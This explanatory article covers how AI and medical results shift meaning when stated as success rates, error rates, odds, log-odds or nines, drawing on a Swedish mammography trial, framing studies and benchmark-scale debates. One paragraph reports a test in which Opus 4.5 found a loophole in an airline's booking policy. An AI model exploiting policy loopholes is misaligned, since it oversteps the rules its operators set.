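# Success rates and error rates in reports of AI capability and safety

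## One result written as a success rate, an error rate, odds and nines

A success rate is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, and an error rate is the share that fail, so the two add up to 100%. In artificial intelligence (AI), developers, outside testers and regulators use these rates to describe what a system can do and how safely it behaves, such as how many programming problems it solves, how many attacks on it get through, or how often it breaks a rule. A system whose success rate rises from 98% to 99% has halved its error rate. People judge the same result differently depending on whether it is given as a success rate or an error rate. Statisticians also write such results as odds, log-odds or a "number of nines".

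### The Swedish mammography study

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a randomised study of breast-cancer screening with 105,934 women in Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the usual practice in Europe. In the other group, an AI system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious findings. The researchers also counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening had not detected and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

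Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers and screening without it caught 73.8%. The absolute change is the difference between the two, 6.7 percentage points. The relative change is that difference divided by the starting value, 6.7 / 73.8, or about 9%. The same results can be written as miss rates of 19.5% with AI and 26.2% without it. The difference is still 6.7 points, but dividing it by the smaller starting value gives a relative fall of about 26%. A press officer could correctly report either a detection rate 9% higher or a miss rate about a quarter lower.

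Percentage points and per cent are easy to mix up. Among women with extremely dense breasts, the detection rate was 71.1% in the AI group and 60% in the control group. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging (2026) called this an "11.1 percent increase", but it is an increase of 11.1 percentage points, or 18.5% in relative terms.

None of these percentages compares numbers of cancers. ecancer's news report on the study, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), gives the counts. Screening detected 338 of 420 cancers with AI and 262 of 355 without it. Radiologists with AI therefore found 29% more cancers, although the share detected was only 9% higher. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, which is 12% fewer, although their share of all cancers was 26% lower. An earlier analysis by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues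 (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, used all screened women as the denominator and so arrived at the 29% directly, with 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without.

The gap between 9% and 29% comes from the denominators, 420 and 355. The two groups were almost equal in size and randomly assigned, so they presumably started with about the same number of tumours. Radiologists with AI found 76 more tumours, yet interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the remaining 65 might have surfaced after the follow-up ended, others might never have caused harm, which doctors call overdiagnosis, and luck may account for a part. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical diagnosis, notes that the study did not measure overdiagnosis. Each extra detection was added to both the numerator and the denominator, so a change in the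 share is a poor guide to the change in the count.

The "12% fewer" is the researchers' best estimate, but the difference could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of interval-cancer rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 35% to a rise of 18%, including no change. The researchers had set out to exclude a rise of more than 20%, and they did.

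### Odds, log-odds and nines

In AI testing, a trial is one run of a system on one task, and it ends in a success or a failure. (Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the term in the same way.) The success rate, p, is the share of trials that succeed, and the error rate is 1 − p. When a system answers each test question once, people usually call p the accuracy.

The odds of success are p / (1 − p), or successes per failure. In the Swedish study the odds that screening would catch a cancer were 338 to 82 with AI, or 4.1 to 1, and 262 to 93 without, or 2.8 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.46. The likelihood of catching a cancer rose by only 9%, so it is wrong to read the odds ratio as "46% more likely to be caught". This misreading is an old problem in medicine. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios and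 Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* gives an example in which 85% of patients survive on a drug and 70% on a placebo. The odds ratio is 2.4, but the chance of survival is only 1.2 times as high on the drug, and the chance of death is half as high. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of the probabilities only when the outcome is rare, say below 10%. For an AI system that seldom fails, the rare outcome is failure, so the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the error rates. Going from 99% to 99.9% success cuts the error rate tenfold and raises the odds of success 10.1-fold.

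Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). They are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below, and they have no upper or lower limit. They are appealing partly because they fit a simple model of testing in which each system has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty. In this model, a fixed gain in ability always changes the log-odds by the same amount, but its effect on the percentage depends on the starting point. Multiplying the odds by four takes a system from 50% to 80%, doing so again takes it to 94.1%, and a third time takes it to 98.5%. Whether real progress in AI comes in equal steps on this scale is an empirical question.

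A success rate p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Each additional nine cuts the error rate to a tenth. Engineers use this measure for systems that are supposed to work nearly all the time. The blog The Technium gives the example of electricity supply, where a household loses about a working day of power a year at 99.9% and about an hour at 99.99%.

| Success rate | Error rate | Odds of success | Log-odds (natural) | Nines |
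|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 2.00 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 999 to 1 | 6.91 | 3.00 |

Raising a success rate from 90% to 95% halves the errors, and so does raising it from 98% to 99%, although the first step is five times as many percentage points. Both steps add 0.30 nines, and they are nearly equal on the log-odds scale, at 0.75 and 0.70. Which description is useful depends on the reader's purpose. Percentage points are useful to someone who must repair every failure, because the first step removes 50 failures per 1,000 trials and the second removes only 10. The ratio of the error rates is more useful to someone who wants to leave the system alone for as long as possible, because both steps double the average run between failures,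 from 10 trials to 20 and from 50 to 100.

A ratio alone can be very misleading when the rates are small. *What's the Risk*, a guide to these measures for medical readers, gives the example of two studies, one with risks of 0.2% and 0.1% and the other with risks of 90% and 45%. Both have a relative risk of 2, but the absolute differences are 0.1 and 45 percentage points. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to be wary of studies that publish only relative measures. The same advice applies to AI, where a claim of "half the errors" needs the two error rates beside it, and preferably the counts.

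Log-odds in base 10 nearly equal the number of nines when the success rate is high, but the two scales differ widely when it is low. *upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the base-10 log-odds of 0.9999 are about 4, which is also its number of nines, and that the log-odds of failure are the log-odds of success with the sign reversed. Nines have no such symmetry. When a system's success rate rises from 1% to 10%, its natural log-odds go from −4.60 to −2.20, a step as large as the one from 90% to 99%. Its nines go only from 0.004 to 0.046, a change too small to notice on a chart, so nines are a poor way to track an ability that is just appearing. Neither scale has a finite value for a perfect score. A system that passes 50 trials out of 50 would get infinitely many nines, which is more than 50 trials can establish.

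### Whose success the test counts

In much safety testing, unlike in the examples so far, success is the bad outcome. Suppose a test measures whether a model can break into a computer network, and its success rate goes from 5% to 10%. The model's success rate has doubled, which is easy to miss if the result is written as an error rate falling from 95% to 90%. Similarly, if a filter that used to block 99% of attacks now blocks 98%, the defender's success rate has dropped by only one point, but the attacker's has doubled from 1% to 2%. It usually helps to report the rare outcome that somebody would worry about, with its before and after values.

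Readers can't always tell from a measure's name whether a higher score is better. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching the web or changing database records. One of their measures is "compliance", the share of tasks in which the agent breaks none of a set of rules, so a higher score is better. They also mention other safety research that measures compliance with harmful requests, where a high score means the model did what a malicious user asked.

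A success rate also depends on who decided what counts as success. Anthropic describes a customer-service test in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's booking policy. The grader marked the trial as a failure, although Anthropic says the customer got a better solution. Grading mistakes can also be widespread. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a well-known test of this sort, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. The agents' measured accuracy was significantly higher on the clean tasks, so some of the failures counted against the agents had been caused by errors in the test.

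### What an average leaves out

In the Swedish study, Hernström and colleagues also counted the women whom radiologists called back for further examination, 1,110 with AI and 1,027 without. Subtracting the cancers found leaves 772 and 765 false alarms. If every interval cancer and every false alarm counts as one error, the two methods made 854 and 858 errors in about 53,000 women each, so both have an accuracy of 98.4%. This figure does not show the difference in cancer detection, because fewer than one woman in a hundred had a cancer to find and a missed tumour counts the same as an unnecessary recall.

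This problem of severity is sharper in AI benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare systems. Rabanser and colleagues observe that a mean success rate does not distinguish a formatting slip from a deleted file. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures of AI agents are benign and a few are catastrophic. Weighting failures by severity only partly solves the problem. Rabanser and colleagues compute a safety score as 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations, with weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks and an agent with high-severity violations in 1% of tasks both score 0.99. The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities would hide the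 rare disasters.

A single success rate also doesn't show how hard the questions were. A model that solves 95% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones scores 84% on a benchmark with four easy tasks for every hard one, but 67.5% on an even mix. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) therefore ask evaluators to say whether they mean accuracy on the benchmark's fixed questions or on the wider population of similar questions. The second is less certain because a different sample of questions would have given a different score, and two models can differ clearly on the first but not on the second. Evaluators also can't simply trust the difficulty labels that come with a test. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, the question writers' labels were only weakly related to how hard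 the questions proved for 22 language models.

This also makes the halved error rates in the table harder to interpret. A model whose success rate rises from 90% to 95% may have become half as likely to fail at each task. Or it may now succeed at half of the tasks it used to fail and still fail the other half every time, in which case a user whose work resembles the tasks it still fails has gained nothing.

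An average also hides variation between runs of the same task. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes work by Keller and colleagues, gives two examples from one benchmark. A group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical statements are valid. On the table problems, their results varied less between runs of the same question, but more from one question to the next, than on the logic problems.

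Suppose agent A always solves eight tasks out of ten and never solves the other two, while agent B has an 80% chance of solving each of the ten. Both have a success rate of 80%, but a user can learn not to give A the two tasks it cannot do, whereas B may fail on any task. Repeated attempts reveal the difference, whether the measure is the chance of at least one success in k attempts (pass@k) or of success in all k (pass^k). Rabanser and colleagues use a more direct measure. They estimate each task's success rate p over several runs, compute (2p − 1)², and average the results across tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, and a task that succeeds half the time contributes 0. Using the true success rates, A would score 1 and B would score 0.36.

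Rabanser and colleagues applied this to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times on τ-bench and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Consistency was low throughout, and agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. More capable models were not reliably more consistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of reaching a solution.

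## How people judge the same rate worded as success or as failure

Psychologists call it a framing effect when people respond differently to two descriptions of the same facts. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients with chronic illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some read how many people survive each treatment, and others read how many die.

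Respondents chose between surgery and radiation after reading either survival or death figures for both treatments. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the treatment, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. With radiation, all 100 survive the treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five. Surgery is more dangerous at first but better in the long run. Overall, 75% of respondents chose surgery when they read the survival figures and 58% when they read the death figures. The difference appeared in all three groups of respondents, including physicians. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, give the original explanation, that going from no deaths to 10 feels like a bigger change than going from 100 survivors to 90.

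Macchi and Zulato repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan and got a much larger effect, with 81.3% choosing surgery in the survival version and 20.0% in the mortality version. The choices of medicine and statistics students shifted, as did those of students in other subjects. The mortality version gives running totals for surgery (10 dead during treatment, 32 by one year, 66 by five years), and some students mistakenly added these up and objected that 108 people out of 100 had died. Adding up the radiation totals the same way gives 101 deaths, so surgery looks worse in the long run too.

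In a second experiment with 180 students, Macchi and Zulato reworded the deaths as "22 more" and "34 more", and the effect almost vanished. With the new wording, 73.3% chose surgery in the survival version and 71.1% in the mortality version, compared with 64.4% and 22.2% with the original text. About 45 people read each version, so the 95% confidence interval for the 2.2-point difference is wide, from roughly −16 to +21 percentage points. That rules out a gap as large as the 42 points found in Milan with the original text, but not the 17 points found in 1982. Misreading probably explains most of the Milan result and perhaps only part of the 1982 result.

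Levin and Gaeth (1988), in *How Consumers Are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, found that consumers rated ground beef more favourably when it was labelled "75% lean" than when it was labelled "25% fat". The difference shrank once they had tasted the meat. In another 1988 experiment, by Levin and other colleagues, people rated a medical treatment as more effective when it had a "50% success rate" than when it had a "50% failure rate". Both versions use the same number, so the wording must have caused the difference.

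The wording affects some people more than others. Braun, Gaeth and Levin (1997), in *Framing Effects with Differential Impact*, labelled chocolate "20% fat" or "80% fat-free" and found an effect only among women, who cared more about the fat content. Peters and Levin, in *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect*, used a different kind of problem, a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, and found that wording had a large effect on people who were poor with numbers.

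It is also unclear how much wording matters in real medical decisions. In *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions*, Siminoff and Fetting studied 100 patients deciding on further treatment for breast cancer and found no significant link between the wording of the outcomes and the treatment chosen. However, the patients' physicians tended to word the outcomes in similar ways, so there was little variation from which to detect an effect.

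### Relative and absolute risk

The gap can be much larger when the wording also changes the type of number. Hagström, Gunnarsson and Rosenfeld (2013), in *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better*, put two pairs of questions to Swedish general practitioners at lectures. In the first pair, 90 of 132 doctors (68%) said they would take a drug that cut their ten-year risk of cardiovascular death by 50%, but 25 of 136 (18%) said yes when the same effect was worded as a rise from 98% to 99% in their chance of avoiding such a death. In the second pair, 86% accepted a 33% cut in the risk of a cardiovascular event, and 16% accepted a rise from 97% to 98% in the chance of avoiding one.

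The doctors may have been rational. The 50% question gave no starting risk, so a doctor who pictured a fall from 20% to 10% could sensibly accept the drug and then decline it for a fall from 2% to 1%. The questions also differed in several ways at once, since one was about a relative fall in deaths and the other about an absolute rise in survival. The same audiences answered both, always with the relative version first. Hagström and colleagues concede that showing each doctor only one version might have been better.

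Systematic reviews summarised in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, a randomised trial about statins, found that people who read a relative risk reduction perceive a larger effect, and more often choose treatment, than people who read the absolute reduction or the "number needed to treat". This last figure is 1 divided by the absolute reduction, and it is the number of people who must take a drug for one of them to benefit. According to *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation*, clinicians are also more inclined to prescribe a drug when told that it halves the risk of death than when told that it cuts the risk from 2% to 1%, or that 100 patients must take it to prevent one death.

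The number needed to treat shows what a relative reduction leaves out. A drug that halves a risk of 20% helps one in 10 people who take it, while a drug that halves a risk of 2% helps one in 100. Both drugs lower the risk by 50%, but a patient weighing side effects or cost needs to know how many people the drug helps.

Relative figures make harms look bigger too, so they can help someone raise alarm as easily as sell a product. *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication* (Hembroff, Holmes-Rovner and Wills, 2004) surveyed 952 adults in Michigan about a hypothetical drug against bone disease. Before they heard of any extra risk, 66.8% would have recommended it to a female friend. Fewer would after hearing that it raised the risk of breast cancer, and the drop was significantly larger when the interviewer gave the extra risk in relative terms.

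### Accuracy and error in descriptions of AI systems

Experiments with AI systems have given weaker and less consistent results. *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (Hunsicker, König and Langer, 2025) reports an experiment in which 468 people were asked to choose one of three systems for use in medicine, hiring, credit scoring or criminal justice. The most accurate system was right 95% of the time but gave no insight into its decisions, and the most transparent was right 75% of the time. Half of the conditions described performance as accuracy rates, and the other half as error rates of 5%, 15% and 25%.

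Hunsicker and colleagues expected that people who read error rates would more often pick the most accurate system. The wording had no significant effect on the choice (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 1.14). But people who read accuracy rates rated the system they had picked higher on five-point scales, by 0.17 points for competence and 0.18 points for trust. The wording accounted for about 1% of the variation in trust. The researchers dropped participants who could not recall the wording or the setting, so even these small effects come from people who had paid attention.

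Reliance means acting on a system's advice, which is different from reporting trust in it on a questionnaire. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) measured reliance directly. In the first experiment, 175 university students classified images of tissue as diseased or healthy by whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI advised them on 60 images and was wrong on 10, always on images with 40% dark cells and 60% light. One group had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third had read no figure.

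| What participants had read | Errors on the misleading images, with AI advice | Errors on the same kind of image, after the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| No figure | 29% | 19% |

Vicente and Matute's statistical tests don't support their conclusion that stressing errors protected people more than stressing accuracy, although the averages fall in the order expected from a framing effect. The only significant difference between groups was between those told "20% wrong" and those given no figure, in the second half of the assisted phase. At that stage, the two groups given a figure did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.997). The fact that only one of them differed significantly from the uninformed group is not evidence that they differed from each other.

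At the end of the experiment, Vicente and Matute asked the students to estimate how often the AI had been wrong. The "80% correct" group gave a higher average estimate (35%) than the "20% wrong" group (27%), which is also hard to explain as a simple framing effect. The "80% correct" group's estimates were much more spread out, so a few students may have simply entered the 80% they had read.

Earlier experiments had mixed results. Lacson and colleagues (2005) found that people used an automated aid for spotting letters differently when it was described as "80% correct" than when it was described as "20% incorrect". Septiari and Goedono (2019) found that people accepted advice more often from an aid described as correct in 8 out of 10 cases than from one described as incorrect in 2 out of 10. Two papers give different accounts of one 2020 experiment. Hunsicker and colleagues write that participants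 accepted an AI's advice more readily after reading that it had 80% accuracy than after reading that it had a 20% error rate, while Vicente and Matute report no difference. Both papers report that participants accepted the advice most readily when they were given no figure at all.

That last result is probably the more important one for anyone who designs a warning. In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, with 198 people, one group read a message that gave no rate but said AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. That group made errors on about 17% of the images where the AI misled them, compared with about 30% for the others. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people who ask large language models about their health, messages about risk lowered trust, and messages about health risks lowered it further. Before reading any messages, the participants with the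 least accurate idea of how these models work trusted them most. So reminding people that a system fails, and how, seems to affect them more than the choice between "20% wrong" and "80% correct", although none of these studies compared the two directly.

### What a speaker's choice of wording gives away

People choose their words for reasons, so a listener can learn something from whether a speaker says "80% correct" or "20% wrong". Sher and McKenzie (2006) call this information leakage. Someone who describes a treatment by how many patients die may be hinting that the deaths are worth worrying about, and a patient who takes the hint has not made a logical error. This is a good reply to the many psychologists who treat framing effects as a bias, and who argue that a rational person should respond to both wordings in the same way because they are logically equivalent.

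The choice to report accuracy or error could indicate how a system compares with its rivals. Suppose, as an invented example, that a reader knows a system is right 80% of the time but not whether that is good for the job. There are 100 reports on systems that beat their rivals and 100 on systems that fall short. Accuracy is given in 80 of the first hundred and 40 of the second, and the rest give the error rate. The better systems are then the subject of 67% of the reports that give accuracy (80 of 120), but only 25% of those that give the error rate (20 of 80). A reader who trusts a system described as "80% correct" more than one described as "20% wrong" is therefore drawing a sound inference, even though the rate is the same.

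The argument depends on the wording varying with the facts. If every developer reports accuracy whatever the result, readers can't infer from the word "accuracy" how good the result is, and a reader who still finds it reassuring is making an error. The same is true when a salesperson always picks the more flattering wording. In an experiment, the wording is also uninformative because the researcher assigns it at random, but participants usually don't know that and may be following a habit that serves them well elsewhere.

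If people use wording as a clue, it should matter less when they have better evidence. The beef experiment fits this, since tasting the meat weakened the label's effect, although Levin and Gaeth's explanation is that people averaged the label with the taste. Hunsicker and colleagues' result also fits, because their participants saw three systems side by side, all described in the same terms, so the wording gave them no reason to think any one was better. Neither experiment tested information leakage, though, and a plain emotional response to words like "fat" and "error" could explain much of the same evidence.

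Macchi and Zulato raise a related objection. Their students misunderstood the totals because they expected each new number to add something to the last, as numbers in a conversation usually do. They did not infer anything from the choice to mention deaths. A clearer text fixes that misunderstanding, but a reader could still wonder why the writer chose to mention deaths.

### Formats that reduce the effect

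Readers might read something into the choice between a success rate and an error rate, and giving both rates removes that choice. "Of 1,000 tasks, the old model completed 980 and failed 20, and the new model completed 990 and failed 10" gives both rates for each model, including the starting point. Using the same denominator throughout saves the reader from comparing 1 in 50 with 1 in 100.

Parts of this format have reasonably good evidence. The reviews summarised in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* found that, when people had the baseline risk, they judged a treatment's effect more accurately from the percentages with and without treatment than from a relative reduction. Counts should also not overlap. In a third experiment, Macchi and Zulato showed 430 people only the deaths. With running totals, 17.0% chose surgery and 51.8% thought the numbers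 were wrong. With the additional deaths in each period, those figures were 68.5% and 11.4%.

Giving counts is not enough to keep the wording from affecting people's judgment if the counts show only successes or only failures. Hunsicker and colleagues put a count beside each percentage, such as 85 correct predictions in 100 cases, and still found small effects on trust. Septiari and Goedono also used counts, "8 out of 10" and "2 out of 10".

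Readers' preferences are also an unreliable guide to choosing a format. In *How Should the Impact of Different Presentations of Treatment Effects*, a randomised trial with 770 participants, 51% preferred the relative risk reduction to five absolute formats, although it is the format most likely to make an effect look large.

Even people who understand a system's accuracy rate well may not know when to rely on it. Gaole He, Stefan Buijsman and colleagues used familiar analogies to explain an AI's stated accuracy to people who were predicting loan outcomes. The analogies did not lead people to rely on the AI appropriately, possibly because they overestimated their own ability at the task. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, the students who had read no figure gave the most accurate estimate of the AI's error rate among the three groups (22%, when the true rate was 17%), but they followed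 its bad advice most often. It would have helped them more to know that the AI was always wrong on images with a slight majority of light cells.

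## How the scale of a chart creates jumps, plateaus and gaps

The choice of vertical scale can change the shape of the trend in a chart of AI progress. The same series of models can seem to improve suddenly on one scale, steadily on another, and more and more slowly on a third.

### Jumps

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which they defined as abilities that small language models lack and large ones have. On their charts, small models scored no better than chance at a task, and scores rose sharply above a certain size. Nobody could predict from the small models' results where the rise would start. This worried AI safety researchers, because a dangerous ability might appear with as little warning.

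Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that these jumps came mainly from the way researchers scored the answers. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a digit or part of a word. Its loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct token. (The exponential of the average loss is the perplexity.) Loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow, roughly as a power of the number of parameters, N:

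loss = (N / c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0

The chance of getting one token right is therefore p = exp(−loss). Suppose the answer has L tokens, the grader accepts it only if all of them are right, and mistakes on different tokens are independent. Then

success rate = p^L = exp(−L × loss)

If a researcher counts wrong tokens instead, an answer of L tokens, each correct with probability p, contains L(1 − p) wrong tokens on average, which falls gradually as p rises. The table shows this for six hypothetical models giving ten-token answers, each model with half the loss of the one before.

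| Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right | Log-odds that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 36.8% | 6.3 | 0.005% | −10.0 |
| 0.500 | 60.7% | 3.9 | 0.7% | −5.0 |
| 0.250 | 77.9% | 2.2 | 8.2% | −2.4 |
| 0.125 | 88.2% | 1.2 | 28.7% | −0.9 |
| 0.063 | 93.9% | 0.6 | 53.5% | 0.1 |
| 0.031 | 96.9% | 0.3 | 73.2% | 1.0 |

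When whole answers are scored, the first two models look incapable, and the ability seems to appear between the third model and the fifth. The number of wrong tokens falls at every step, with no sudden change. The log-odds scale moves the jump to the beginning instead of straightening the curve, since the biggest improvement on that scale is the first, from 0.005% to 0.7%, and every later step is smaller.

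A short test can hide the early progress. On a test of 100 questions, the second model has about an even chance of getting none right, and the first would average one correct answer in about 22,000 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits and had to be exactly right, the scores jumped. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer, the improvement was smooth. Extra test questions showed that even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts. The researchers acknowledge that mistakes on different tokens are not independent, so the formula matches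 the general shape of the results but not the exact values.

Multiple-choice grading also produces jumps, because a model gets 1 if it gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. With two options, a shift from 45% to 55% takes its grade from 0 to 1. The Brier score, here the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option, only falls from 0.30 to 0.20. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, Schaeffer and colleagues found possible jumps under at most 5 of 39 scoring methods. Two methods, multiple-choice grading and exact match, accounted for over 92% of the examples that Wei had listed by hand. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench results use those two methods, since widely used methods would account for most of the jumps whatever caused them. In a more convincing, direct test, the researchers took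 tasks on which Google's LaMDA models jumped under multiple-choice grading and switched to the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. Networks that compress and rebuild pictures improved smoothly when the researchers measured average squared error, but their scores jumped when the researchers counted only the pictures with an error below a cut-off. Scores for networks that classify handwritten characters jumped when the networks had to classify every character in a set correctly. So a scoring rule alone can turn smooth improvement into a jump. The researchers stressed that they were not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities.

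Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often want the exact answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and partial credit for 37 is of little use. A smoother measure would be valuable if it could predict when the exact score will start to rise, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that one could. Wei also gave examples where changing the measure does not remove the jump. When models convert words into phonetic symbols, the loss has a sharp kink, and on some BIG-Bench tasks the measures that give partial credit rise abruptly at the same model size as the other measures.

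On still other tasks, performance gets worse over several model sizes and then rises sharply. This is the hardest case for the p^L explanation, because if p rises steadily, p^L rises too, whatever the answer length.

Wei also plotted the error rate on a logarithmic scale, and the jumps kept their shape. This is a weak test because the logarithm of the error rate, like the number of nines, barely changes when an ability is just appearing. The first two models in the table have error rates of 99.995% and 99.3%, although the second succeeds about 150 times as often as the first.

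In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, Boaz Barak illustrates the dispute with an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump grows gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak replies to Schaeffer and colleagues that many real tasks have such a hurdle, since one wrong step can ruin a long chain of reasoning. People may also not know how to split a complex task into predictable parts until somebody has solved it. They could then forecast the next model's loss accurately and still not know which new tasks the model will manage.

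Barak describes an experiment in which a network learns to tell whether certain bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The error rate drops abruptly, and so does the loss, which is a continuous measure. Only the network's internal weights on the relevant bits grow more gradually, and a researcher can track those weights only by knowing which bits matter.

Later work made average scores more predictable. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2024 studies, by Owen and by Ruan and colleagues, in which benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of training compute. The argument about single tasks remains open, because the average of a hundred tasks can rise smoothly even if each task jumps at a different model size. Somebody worried about one dangerous task therefore learns little from the average.

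### Plateaus

At the other end of the scale, a percentage must level off as it nears 100%. In the ARC-AGI tests, from the ARC Prize Foundation, AI systems must work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten entries that scored exactly 98.5% on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, from Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 to GPT-6.2 in November. A chart of these scores shows five months without progress. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the same ten entries range from 89.2% to 95.8%.

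Converting the ARC-AGI-1 scores to log-odds doesn't separate the ten models, because all ten scored 98.5%, which is 4.2 on that scale. Perhaps every model fails the same few puzzles, and some of those puzzles may have faulty or ambiguous answers.

The scale makes more difference on ARC-AGI-2. According to ARC Prize (2025), the best commercial model it had verified by December 2025 scored 37.6%. Fable 5 scored 89.2% the following June, and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November. The gains were 52 percentage points in six months and then 7 points in five months, so the monthly pace fell to about a seventh of what it had been. In log-odds the gains were 2.6 and 1.0, so the monthly pace fell to a little under half. Progress slowed on both scales, but on a percentage chart it looks as if it nearly stopped.

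Test designers deal with ceilings through item response theory, which includes the model of ability minus difficulty mentioned earlier. They developed it to compare students who had sat different exams. The research organisation Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

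score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that says how sharply the benchmark separates models near its own level. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and each extra index point adds α to the log-odds.

The slope strongly affects how fast a model's expected score rises with its index. Epoch AI gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. A ten-point gain multiplies the odds of success by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8 on ARC-AGI.

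The zero and unit of the index are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. Its November 2026 newsletter reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra. That gap would barely show on ARC-AGI, where the formula predicts 99.3% for a model at 169 and 99.8% for one at 174. On WeirdML it predicts 87% and 91%. The index avoids the plateau by relying on benchmarks that still separate the models, and Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

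Fable 5.2 scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. The prediction was only 1.3 percentage points too high, but the true error rate was about six times the predicted one. The formula assumes that every benchmark's curve rises to 100%, which would be false for a test with a few faulty questions.

Epoch AI reports that the best score on the index has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. The formula guarantees only that equal gains multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by equal factors. Even this depends on assuming that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and steepness. A different S-shape might fit the scores about as well and would space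 the models differently. If each benchmark could have its own curve, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

The choice of benchmarks can also change the slope of the trend. Test writers favor tasks that current models can almost do, and many newer benchmarks concentrate on mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning, which suit reasoning models. These tendencies may explain part of the faster rise since 2024. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can also train models to score well on particular benchmarks.

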